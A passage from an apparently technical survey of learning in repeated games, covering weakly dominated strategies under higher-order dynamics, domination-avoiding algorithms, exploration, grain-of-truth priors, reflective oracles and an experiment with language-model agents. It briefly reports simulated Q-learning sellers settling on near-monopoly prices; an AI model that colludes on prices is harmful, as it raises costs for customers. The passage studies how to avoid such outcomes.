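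$$y_a(t)=\int_0^t (t-s)\,u_a(s)\,ds,$$

where $u_a(s)$ is what the action would have earned at time $s$.

If the other agent's errors shrink from 10 per cent towards zero, as in the first calculation, the logarithm of the odds of Guarded to Direct approaches $0.63t-0.65$ instead of stopping at 0.63. Direct then falls below 1 per cent after about 8 units of time and keeps falling.

Under the general theorem, every weakly dominated strategy dies out under dynamics of second or higher order, provided that every action starts with positive probability and the learner starts at rest, with no tendency already built up towards any action. The result still holds if the initial tendency is small, but a large one can let a weakly dominated strategy survive. The other agents may behave in any way that changes continuously. Weakly dominated strategies die out more slowly than strictly dominated ones,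 unless the relevant errors stay above some fixed share of play, in which case both die out equally fast.

Momentum can also carry the learner in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the first player chooses X, Y or Z, and Y always pays 1 more than Z. The second player's payoffs are:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fight | 0 | 0 | 3 |

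Z dies out, and Share then weakly dominates Fight. But Fight does well while Z lasts, and from some starting points it gains enough speed before Z disappears to survive. Higher-order learning therefore guarantees only one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Dekel and Fudenberg defended this procedure for players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

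The double sum gives the most weight to the oldest experience, which Laraki and Mertikopoulos concede may look counter-intuitive, since learners usually discount old observations. When protection lowers the payoff, this weighting makes the learner slower to give it up after the danger has passed. Suppose Guarded yields only 9 against Comply, and a partner errs 20 per cent of the time for 100 units of time and then never again. An ordinary replicator learner that starts with even odds moves towards Guarded and is back at even odds 40 units after the errors stop. The second-order learner needs about 115 units.

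Laraki and Mertikopoulos describe another approach, by Dieter Balkenborg, Josef Hofbauer and Christoph Kuzmics, in which players move only towards strategies that are best replies to a whole range of behaviour close to the current behaviour. This also eliminates weakly dominated strategies, but the players must know what payoffs they would get if the others behaved slightly differently. An agent with a full-support lexicographic probability system (LPS) needs similar knowledge, and it can then avoid Direct before anyone has made a mistake.

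### Domination-avoiding learners

The theorems above describe learning in continuous time, whereas algorithms act in separate rounds. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study such algorithms and ask which of them cannot arrive at high prices as two simulated sellers did in a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Those sellers set prices by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They usually arrived at prices that captured roughly 70 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

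Their definition starts from an agent's record of play. Action $a'$ empirically dominates action $a$, up to a tolerance $\delta$, if $a$ would have done at least as well as $a'$ in no more than a fraction $\delta$ of the rounds so far:

$$\big|\{s\le t : r_s(a)\ge r_s(a')\}\big|\le \delta t,$$

where $r_s(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $s$. An agent is *domination-avoiding* if it learns almost never to choose such actions. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be some $\delta>0$ such that, over a long enough run, the agent is expected to choose $\delta$-dominated actions in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds.

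Many standard algorithms are domination-avoiding, provided that two actions' payoffs differ by at least some fixed amount whenever they differ at all, which is always true in a finite game. These include *fictitious play*, which chooses a best response to the observed frequencies of the others' actions, and *mean-based* learners, which rarely choose an action whose average payoff has fallen clearly below another's. Multiplicative weights, the discrete-time counterpart of the replicator dynamics, also qualifies with either a constant or a suitably decreasing learning rate, but with a constant rate it must be restarted at ever longer intervals to run indefinitely. An agent may also run separate copies of a domination-avoiding algorithm for a finite number of situations.

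Low regret guarantees that an algorithm is domination-avoiding only if the regret is internal. External regret is how much more the agent would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. Nisan and Zerah construct a pattern in which two sellers both charge the same high price in most rounds and occasionally both charge a far higher one. No fixed price would have earned either seller more, because a price suited to the ordinary rounds gives up the large profit from the rare ones, and a price suited to the rare rounds sells almost nothing in the others. Internal regret is how much more the agent would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it used it. The sellers do have internal regret, because each would have earned more by charging slightly less whenever both charged the ordinary price. Nisan and Zerah prove that every algorithm whose average internal regret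 vanishes is domination-avoiding.

Suppose we repeatedly eliminate from a finite game every action that another single action strictly dominates. If all the players are domination-avoiding, the frequency of each eliminated action goes to zero. Once players rarely take the actions eliminated in the first round, actions that were only worth taking against those become empirically dominated too. The theorem doesn't cover dominance by mixtures. For example, suppose one action always yields 4, a second yields 10 or 0 depending on what the opponent does, and a third yields 0 when the second would yield 10 and 10 when it would yield 0. A coin toss between the second and third averages 5 whatever the opponent does, so it is better than the first. But if the opponent alternates, the first action beats each of the others half the time, so neither empirically dominates it.

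In Nisan and Zerah's pricing game, customers shift gradually towards the cheaper of two identical sellers. If the available prices extend to both sides of the competitive price and neighbouring prices are at most $\epsilon$ apart, repeated elimination leaves only prices within $2\epsilon$ of the competitive price. Domination-avoiding sellers therefore charge roughly that price almost all the time. In simulations with Calvano's parameters, 15 possible prices and a million rounds, multiplicative weights and a related algorithm both converged to the competitive price, about 1.47 for a unit cost of 1.

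The theorem does not apply to Q-learning, because Q-learning takes later rounds into account. A seller can learn that cutting its price brings more profit now and a price war afterwards. A high price is strictly dominated within a single round, but a complete plan that includes it need not be dominated in the repeated game. Domination-avoiding agents judge actions by their immediate payoffs, which stops them colluding on prices but can also stop them cooperating where cooperation would be welcome.

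### Why the result doesn't cover weak dominance

The definition of empirical dominance counts ties in favour of the weaker action. Direct does as well as Guarded whenever the other agent complies. If that happens in 80 per cent of rounds, Guarded does better in only 20 per cent, so Direct is not empirically dominated at any tolerance below 0.8. Under this definition, an agent could choose Direct forever, even though it loses an average of 1.2 per round by doing so.

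Some domination-avoiding algorithms do better than the definition requires. Fictitious play chooses Guarded in every round after the first error it observes. The observed frequency of errors may then shrink towards zero, but it stays positive, and any positive frequency makes Guarded the exact best response. Fictitious play therefore acts like an agent with a full-support prior, except that it must first observe an error. If the fallback gives a lower payoff when no error occurs, fictitious play instead compares the observed frequency with the break-even rate of 1/7.

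Multiplicative weights responds more weakly. With the payoffs of the original example and the constant learning rate of 0.005 used in Nisan and Zerah's simulations, ten errors raise the odds of Guarded by a factor of only 1.35. Low internal regret doesn't protect against rare errors either, because if the fraction of rounds with errors goes to zero, so does the average loss from always choosing Direct.

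### Removing actions from a learner's options

Designers sometimes remove an action from a learner's options, which reinforcement learning calls *action masking*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) interprets iterated elimination as repeated masking. The theorems of Nisan and Zerah and of Mertikopoulos and Sandholm show that learners can get through later rounds together without knowing how the others reason, because the others' earlier deletions appear in their behaviour. Garrido-Merchán argues that later rounds require this knowledge, so independent learners can discover only the first round from their own data. His argument holds for a learner facing fixed opponents.

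Masking a strictly dominated action never changes a game's Nash equilibria, since no equilibrium uses it. Masking a weakly dominated action can. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two players share the same payoff:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 |

The game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises: (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d). Actions a and d are weakly dominated, and removing them leaves only (b, c). Neither player loses by this, because each gets a payoff of 1 in all three equilibria.

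The loss can be real if the other agent cares whether the first agent keeps a fallback. In the next game the other agent decides whether to join a project or leave it, and each cell gives the first agent's payoff and then the other's:

| | Other agent joins | Other agent leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Guarded | 10, 0 | 6, 1 |

Guarded weakly dominates Direct, but Direct and joining form an equilibrium. If a designer masks Direct, the other agent does better to leave, and the payoffs fall from 10 and 5 to 6 and 1. Each agent loses 4, even though Guarded earns the first agent at least as much as Direct whatever the other agent does.

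Learning can lead to the same loss. Suppose the replicator dynamics start from an even split between Direct and Guarded, with the other agent leaving 10 per cent of the time. The other agent comes to join always while Direct is still common enough to make joining worthwhile. But if exploration keeps the other agent leaving 1 per cent of the time, Direct slowly declines. After about 27 units of time, its share falls below one sixth, the other agent starts to do better by leaving, and the project collapses. An agent that values the project therefore has a reason to keep using Direct, provided the other agent can observe or learn how often it does so.

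### Exploration as a source of errors

Learners explore by sometimes choosing actions that look inferior. Garrido-Merchán argues that any exploration noise will lead an agent to abandon weakly dominated actions. In his example, if the second player chooses d 1 per cent of the time, the weakly dominated action a earns 0.99 on average and b earns 1.

An agent that sees only its own payoffs needs many rounds to detect such a difference. If the other agent errs 1 per cent of the time, Guarded's average advantage over Direct is 0.06, but individual payoffs vary by much more. The agent must try each action about 1,300 times before the expected difference is twice its standard error. If the other agent stops exploring before then, the first agent may never detect Guarded's advantage.

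The form of exploration also matters. An *epsilon-greedy* learner chooses the action that looks best, except in a small fraction of rounds, when it picks one uniformly at random. A *Boltzmann* learner uses the quantal response formula, so it tries an action less often the worse it looks. Garrido-Merchán links epsilon-greedy learning to perfect equilibrium and Boltzmann learning to proper equilibrium, in which worse errors are much rarer. The second link is doubtful when exploration fades, because Direct's share climbs towards one half if both agents follow the formula and grow more precise together.

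A partner's exploration also determines which errors an agent prepares for. Fallback A helps against Delay, and fallback B helps against Block. A partner that explores uniformly tries Delay and Block equally often, so the two fallbacks earn the same. A Boltzmann partner that loses more by blocking than by delaying tries Delay more often, so the agent learns to choose A. But A is the wrong choice if the partner's errors after training are mostly blocks.

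The rate can mislead the agent in the same way when Guarded yields less than Direct against a partner that makes no errors. If the partner explores more often than the break-even rate during training, the agent learns to choose Guarded, even if the partner hardly ever errs afterwards. With less exploration, it learns Direct, even if errors later become common. It can correct either mistake only if it keeps learning after the partner's behaviour changes.

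## Learning to predict other agents from a prior over their strategies

An agent can try to work out which rule the other agent follows and plan its own play against that rule, instead of shifting towards actions that have done well so far. It then has to consider how its actions affect later rounds. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) describes a game in which Down gives the first player a higher payoff than Up whatever the opponent does. Against a learning opponent, however, the first player ends up with 2 if it keeps choosing Down and 3 if it keeps choosing Up, because the opponent settles on a different reply in each case. In repeated play, admissibility therefore has to apply to plans for the whole interaction, not to single actions.

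A strategy gives an action after every possible history, so a learning rule is itself a strategy. If each agent has two actions, an opponent that reacts only to the agent's past choices has about two billion deterministic strategies for five rounds. For ten rounds, the number has more than 300 digits. If play has no last round, no prior can give every strategy a positive probability, but a prior can still do so for every strategy that a computer program could carry out.

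### The grain of truth

Suppose an agent starts with prior weights on possible opponent strategies $\pi_i$ and updates them by Bayes' rule. After a history $h$, it expects action $a$ with probability

$$P(a\mid h)=\sum_i w_i(h)\,\pi_i(a\mid h),$$

where $w_i(h)$ is the updated weight of strategy $i$. The prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive weight to the strategy the opponent really uses. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced this condition in 1993. Their version is slightly weaker, and requires only that any event with positive probability in real play also have positive probability under the prior. This includes events that concern the whole infinite course of play.

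A grain of truth limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. Suppose the opponent doesn't randomise and its strategy has a prior weight of one in a thousand. Then the agent's prior gives the record of the opponent's actions, however long, a probability of at least one in a thousand, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. This probability is the product of the probabilities the agent gave to the action that occurred in each round. Ten rounds with a probability of one half or less would bring the product below one in a thousand, so there can be at most nine. If the opponent randomises, a similar argument shows that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities.

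Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player in a repeated game has a grain of truth and chooses optimally given its beliefs, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Each player eventually predicts the others well, so its best response to its beliefs is nearly a best response to what they do. The players may remain wrong about situations that never arise.

Finding a set of strategies for which every player can have a grain of truth is difficult. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. One strategy in the set never defects first. If a player's prior covers only these strategies, its best strategy is also to cooperate up to some point and then defect,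 so that strategy is in the set too. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, breaks this arrangement. A player who has just seen a defection may want to cooperate once more to test whether the other is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that. Leike and colleagues call this problem typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than what it predicts.

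### How ranked beliefs respond to a surprise

An agent with a lexicographic probability system (LPS) can start with a wrong primary belief. Suppose its primary belief is that the other agent never errs, and its second belief is that the other errs independently in each round at some fixed rate $p$, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. As long as the other acts correctly, the agent expects no errors.

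The agent then observes nine correct actions followed by an error. Its primary belief gave this record probability zero, so it discards that belief and conditions the second on all ten observations. After $k$ errors in $n$ actions, the expected error rate under a uniform prior is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}=\frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

which is 2/12, or 1/6. If the error had come after 99 correct actions, the expected rate would be 2/102, or about 2 per cent. The clean record made no difference to the agent's predictions while the primary belief lasted, but it counts once the second belief takes over.

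An agent with an ordinary prior might instead give an error a 1 per cent chance from the start. Its reaction to the first error then depends on how it arrived at that figure. One possibility is a prior with 98 per cent on "never errs" and 2 per cent on the uniform range of rates. Another is to start from the uniform range as if the agent had already seen 98 correct actions. The table shows the chance of an error in the next round under each belief:

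| Agent's belief | At the start | After nine correct actions | After nine correct actions and an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked: never errs, then any rate | 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Ordinary: 98% never errs, 2% any rate | 1% | 0.02% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary: as if after 98 correct actions | 1% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The first two agents agree completely after the error, because the error rules out "never errs" for both. Their strong reaction therefore comes from the uniform distribution over error rates, not from ranking the beliefs.

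If the fallback lowers the payoff by 1 when the other agent complies, all three agents choose Direct until the first error. The first two then switch to Guarded, because 1/6 is above the break-even rate of 1/7, while the third keeps choosing Direct. If Direct yields −1000 against an error, the break-even rate falls to 1/1007 and the agents behave differently from the start. The LPS agent chooses Direct until the first error, when it receives the −1000. The second agent starts with Guarded and switches to Direct after four correct actions, while the third switches only after 908.

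The LPS agent may also fail to learn a pattern that is among its beliefs. Suppose the other agent errs in exactly every tenth round, and this pattern is the LPS agent's third belief. The first error removes the primary belief. But the second belief gives every finite record a positive probability, so no later observation can remove it, and the pattern is only ever used to break ties. The agent chooses Guarded for two rounds, until its expected error rate has fallen from 1/6 to the break-even rate of 1/7. After that it always chooses Direct, as its estimate drifts towards 10 per cent, and its long-run average payoff is 9. If it had learned the pattern, it could have chosen Guarded only in every tenth round and averaged 9.6.

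An agent with an ordinary prior finds the pattern even if it gives the pattern very little weight at first. A record with errors in exactly rounds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 has a probability of one under the pattern and about one in 108 million under the uniform range of rates. An agent that gave the pattern one chance in a million and the uniform range the rest would favour the pattern by about 108 to 1 after 50 rounds. So a full-support LPS doesn't necessarily have a grain of truth in any useful sense. To learn to predict, the agent needs a grain of truth in the first belief on its list that survives the evidence.

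### When caution, prediction and optimal play conflict

John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that, in many repeated games, players' beliefs can't meet three desirable conditions at once: players consider a rich variety of opponent strategies, they learn to predict any opponent they consider possible, and their own optimal plans are among those their opponents consider.

The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins the round if the choices match; otherwise Bob wins. Suppose Ann's plan is optimal given her beliefs, and Bob considers that plan possible. Nachbar's richness condition is, roughly, that if Bob considers a plan possible for Ann, she considers simple variations on it possible for him. She must then consider it possible that Bob works out, after each history, which side her plan is less likely to choose, and chooses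 it. If he does this, her plan wins at most half the rounds. But this strategy never randomises, so if she learned to predict it, she could win nearly every round. So either she can't learn to predict it, or her plan isn't optimal.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related difficulty in 2001 for players who don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose each player's payoffs in matching pennies include small random amounts known only to that player, and each cares only about the current round. A player is willing to randomise only if its belief makes it exactly indifferent between the two sides, which has probability zero if the amounts come from a continuous range. Each player therefore picks a definite side, and the other must be nearly certain of that side to predict it well. If both predicted well, Ann would choose Bob's side and Bob would avoid Ann's, which is impossible. So even players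 who make no mistakes can keep surprising each other at a substantial rate.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes a partial way out of Nachbar's result, published by Thomas Norman in 2022. Norman requires players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not after every possible history. This removes the conflict between the two requirements in many games, but not in a class he calls MM\*. In these games, any player who committed to a single action, with the others replying optimally, would get less than the lowest payoff the others could otherwise hold it to. Matching pennies belongs to this class because a player committed to heads always loses but could win half the time by randomising. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because a player committed to defecting gets exactly the payoff the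 other could hold it to.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues constructed a large set of strategies with a grain of truth by using a *reflective oracle*, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

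Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle's rules allow a random answer in that case.

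The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with random numbers and access to the oracle. An agent can average over the whole set according to a prior, and that average is again something such a program can compute. So is the best action. Suppose actions A and B have long-run values $V_A$ and $V_B$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

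$$\frac{V_A-V_B+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. The answer is yes if A is better and no if B is better. If they tie, the oracle may randomise, and the agent acts on whatever answer it gets. The agent's optimal strategy therefore belongs to the set over which it has its prior.

This avoids Nachbar's conflict by giving up some of the richness. A Bob who wants to do the opposite of Ann's plan has to ask the oracle which side she is less likely to choose. When she is equally likely to choose either, the oracle can answer at random, so Bob randomises and Ann has no definite pattern to learn. The construction is also consistent with Foster and Young's result. Their payoffs come from a continuous range, and almost no number in that range is the output of a program, so their players' strategies may lie outside the set.

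The set of possible opponents includes one that errs 1 per cent of the time, so an agent with this prior doesn't need a separate theory of errors. If the prior gives every member of the set positive weight, the agent's optimal plan is also admissible relative to the set. But learning may be slow. A common prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. An opponent whose description takes 1,000 bits, the length of a couple of sentences, could then surprise the agent about a thousand times.

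The result requires all the agents to use the same oracle. Many oracles meet the definition, and the theory doesn't specify which to use. No computer can run an oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that a computer can approximate one. Their procedure builds a growing table of answers, checks it for consistency and backtracks when the check fails. The answers eventually settle, but there is no way to tell from the procedure how close they are to their final values. Functions that can be approximated in this way are called *limit-computable*.

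Players who don't know the rules of the game may also fail to reach equilibrium despite having a grain of truth. In one example, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. The first, which wins when the choices match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always chooses heads. The second wins a third of the rounds and could win two thirds by always choosing tails. But its prior assigns a very high probability to choosing tails even once leading to zero reward forever, so it never does. The prior gives the truth a positive probability, but one too small to make trying tails worthwhile.

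Leike and colleagues address this with *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing within any given margin of a best response approaches one. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for several agents. Agents that learn this way may still respond badly when an error leads to a situation they have not seen, because they learn to predict only what they observe.

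Thompson sampling can also neglect stakes in much the same way as an LPS. Suppose an agent assigns 99 per cent probability to the other agent always complying and 1 per cent to it always erring. If Direct yields −1000 against an error, Guarded is better by about 9 on average, even though it yields less when the other agent complies. The sampling agent nevertheless chooses Direct 99 per cent of the time.

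In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and choose optimally instead of sampling. They give a proof for that case and extend the construction to any finite number of actions. Each player assumes that the others choose their strategies independently from the set, but not that they are rational or in equilibrium. The others may even collude. If the game is unknown, it must belong to a class of games that one can list. Wyeth and colleagues show that all the resulting strategies are limit-computable.

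### Agents that predict themselves

If two agents come from the same model, what one does is evidence about what the other will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds this connection into the prior. Its agents consider hypotheses about the whole universe, including themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as those of others. The prior favours universes with short descriptions. Since two similar agents take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones, each agent starts out expecting some resemblance between itself and others.

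Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth. They assume that some program with access to the oracle generates the universe, including the other agents, and they don't assume that the others choose independently. An agent that notices its own tendency to misread an instruction can therefore predict that a copy will misread it too. An agent whose prior treated their errors as independent would miss this.

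This kind of reasoning can lead an agent to choose a dominated action. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $q$, its expected payoff is $4q$ from cooperating and $q+5(1-q)=5-4q$ from defecting. The agent therefore cooperates if $q$ is above 5/8, although defection strictly dominates cooperation. The usual argument against dominated actions assumes that the agent's belief about the other stays the same whichever action it considers, but here that belief depends on the action.

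Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the agents are. An agent that overestimates this similarity may cooperate with a partner that defects.

### Hypotheses judged by their worst case

All these constructions assume that the truth lies in the prior. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism*, introduced in 2020, relaxes this assumption with hypotheses that describe the other agent only in part. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent values a plan by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. For example, the agent may assume only that the other errs with a probability of at most 2 per cent in each round. Direct is then worth at least 9.8 on average and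 the costly Guarded at least 8.94, so the agent chooses Direct. It doesn't have to know what causes the errors or whether their rate is changing, as long as the limit holds.

One proposal applies this to repeated games, so far only in a simplified form in which each hypothesis lists the actions the others might take at each point, without probabilities. The agent adopts a hypothesis under which it can get a high payoff and follows the best plan for that hypothesis until an observation refutes it, then adopts another. It never runs out of hypotheses, because one of them allows any behaviour and so can't be refuted. If any hypothesis on the list is true, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Agents don't need to share a prior, a list of hypotheses or an oracle.

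In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents would both begin by trying to exploit each other. When this fails, each lowers its demands until the two sets of demands are compatible. The proposal's supporters conjecture, with only an informal argument, that two players typically end up near an outcome where neither could do better without the other doing worse. The guarantee also requires that the agent can always undo the effects of an experiment, so it does not cover an opponent that defects forever after a single defection.

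The simplified version performs poorly when the other agent makes random errors. Suppose the only hypotheses are that the other agent always complies and that it may do anything. After one error, the agent keeps only the second hypothesis and chooses Guarded from then on. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, Guarded averages 0.93 less than Direct. A hypothesis that allows one error in any ten rounds would last longer, but two random errors will eventually fall within ten rounds and refute it. Sets of probability distributions avoid this problem, but the agent then needs a statistical test to decide when the evidence has refuted a hypothesis.

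### Guarantees for a chosen class of opponents

Powers and colleagues accept that no agent can learn to do well against every opponent. The designer instead chooses a target class and asks for good results against its members. For two players, the criterion has three parts:

| Opponent | Required average payoff |
|---|---|
| A member of the target class | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to that opponent |
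| Another copy of the algorithm | An outcome that can't improve for one player without getting worse for the other |
| Anyone else | Within $\varepsilon$ of the maxmin payoff |

The requirements apply only after an initial period of exploration, because some early choices are irreversible. Suppose one possible opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects forever, while another cooperates until the agent first *cooperates*, then defects forever. Either first move would make one of them defect forever. Powers and colleagues also mention an alternative standard, which either first move would meet. It accepts any strategy that no other strategy weakly dominates against the opponents in the class that fit the evidence.

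They give an algorithm for the class of *stationary* opponents, which choose each action with a fixed probability regardless of history. The algorithm first signals to copies of itself by playing one action for a set number of rounds and then another. If there are two actions and each phase lasts ten rounds, the chance that a stationary opponent produces the same sequence is less than one in a million. The agent then learns a best response to stationary opponents and coordinates with copies. If coordination fails, it falls back on maxmin. The exploration period grows only polynomially with the number of players and actions and with the precision required.

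A partner that errs at a fixed rate is stationary, so the algorithm suits the choice between Direct and Guarded, which gives up some payoff. It estimates the error rate and chooses by comparing it with 1/7. A partner whose error rate falls as it learns is outside the class, so the algorithm guarantees only the maxmin payoff of 6. If a copy's mistakes lower the joint payoff too much, the algorithm may also classify the copy as uncooperative and stop coordinating with it.

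The choice of the class of opponents also determines whether the agent can cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only best response to any stationary opponent is to defect. In the version Powers and colleagues use, defecting against tit-for-tat earns 1 per round, while steady cooperation earns 3. They therefore give further algorithms for opponents that react to a limited number of past rounds.

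An opponent who knows about the maxmin guarantee can exploit it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who knows that the other secures its maxmin payoff against any opponent does best by never swerving.

### The "reasonably reasoning" result for language models

Kang asks whether language models could reach equilibrium by this kind of learning without special training. He calls an agent *reasonably reasoning* if it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually responds almost optimally to them along the path of play. His main theorem is that in infinitely repeated games outside Norman's MM\* class, play eventually stays close to what some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce, provided every player is reasonably reasoning and has a grain of truth.

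Kang argues that language models behave less like exact maximisers than like samplers. In his model, an agent draws one opponent strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it. If the beliefs give strategy $g$ probability $p(g)$, the expected loss compared with an optimal response is at most

$$1-\sum_g p(g)^2,$$

where 1 is the full range of payoffs. With 90 per cent on one strategy and 10 per cent on another, the bound is 0.18. It goes to zero as the agent becomes certain. For this to happen, Kang assumes that the agent chooses from a finite menu that includes the opponent's true strategy, and that observed play eventually separates it from any alternative that would call for a different response.

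He tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game of price promotions. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per game. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium:

| Method | Any equilibrium action | A particular cooperative equilibrium | The same, with payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
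| Answer directly, reasoning switched off | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then compare plans | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first column is a weak test, because in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count. The second is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt described the cooperative strategies and told each model to expect the other to follow them, so the models didn't have to discover them. The third method also simulated a set of candidate plans against the inferred strategy and chose the one with the highest payoff. The results show that this method can carry out a cooperative plan that both sides already expect, which simply predicting the next move did not achieve.

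Each model met only a copy of itself with the same instructions. The theory of the menus also leaves little room for mistakes. The strategies on them don't randomise, and Kang justifies his learning assumption on the grounds that a single unexpected action rules out a wrong strategy, but an accidental action would rule out the right strategy just as quickly. A partner that errs 1 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of erring at least once in 200 rounds. Kang suggests that mildly smoothing the beliefs can help in practice. This would give errors a positive probability from the start, but someone would have to choose its size.
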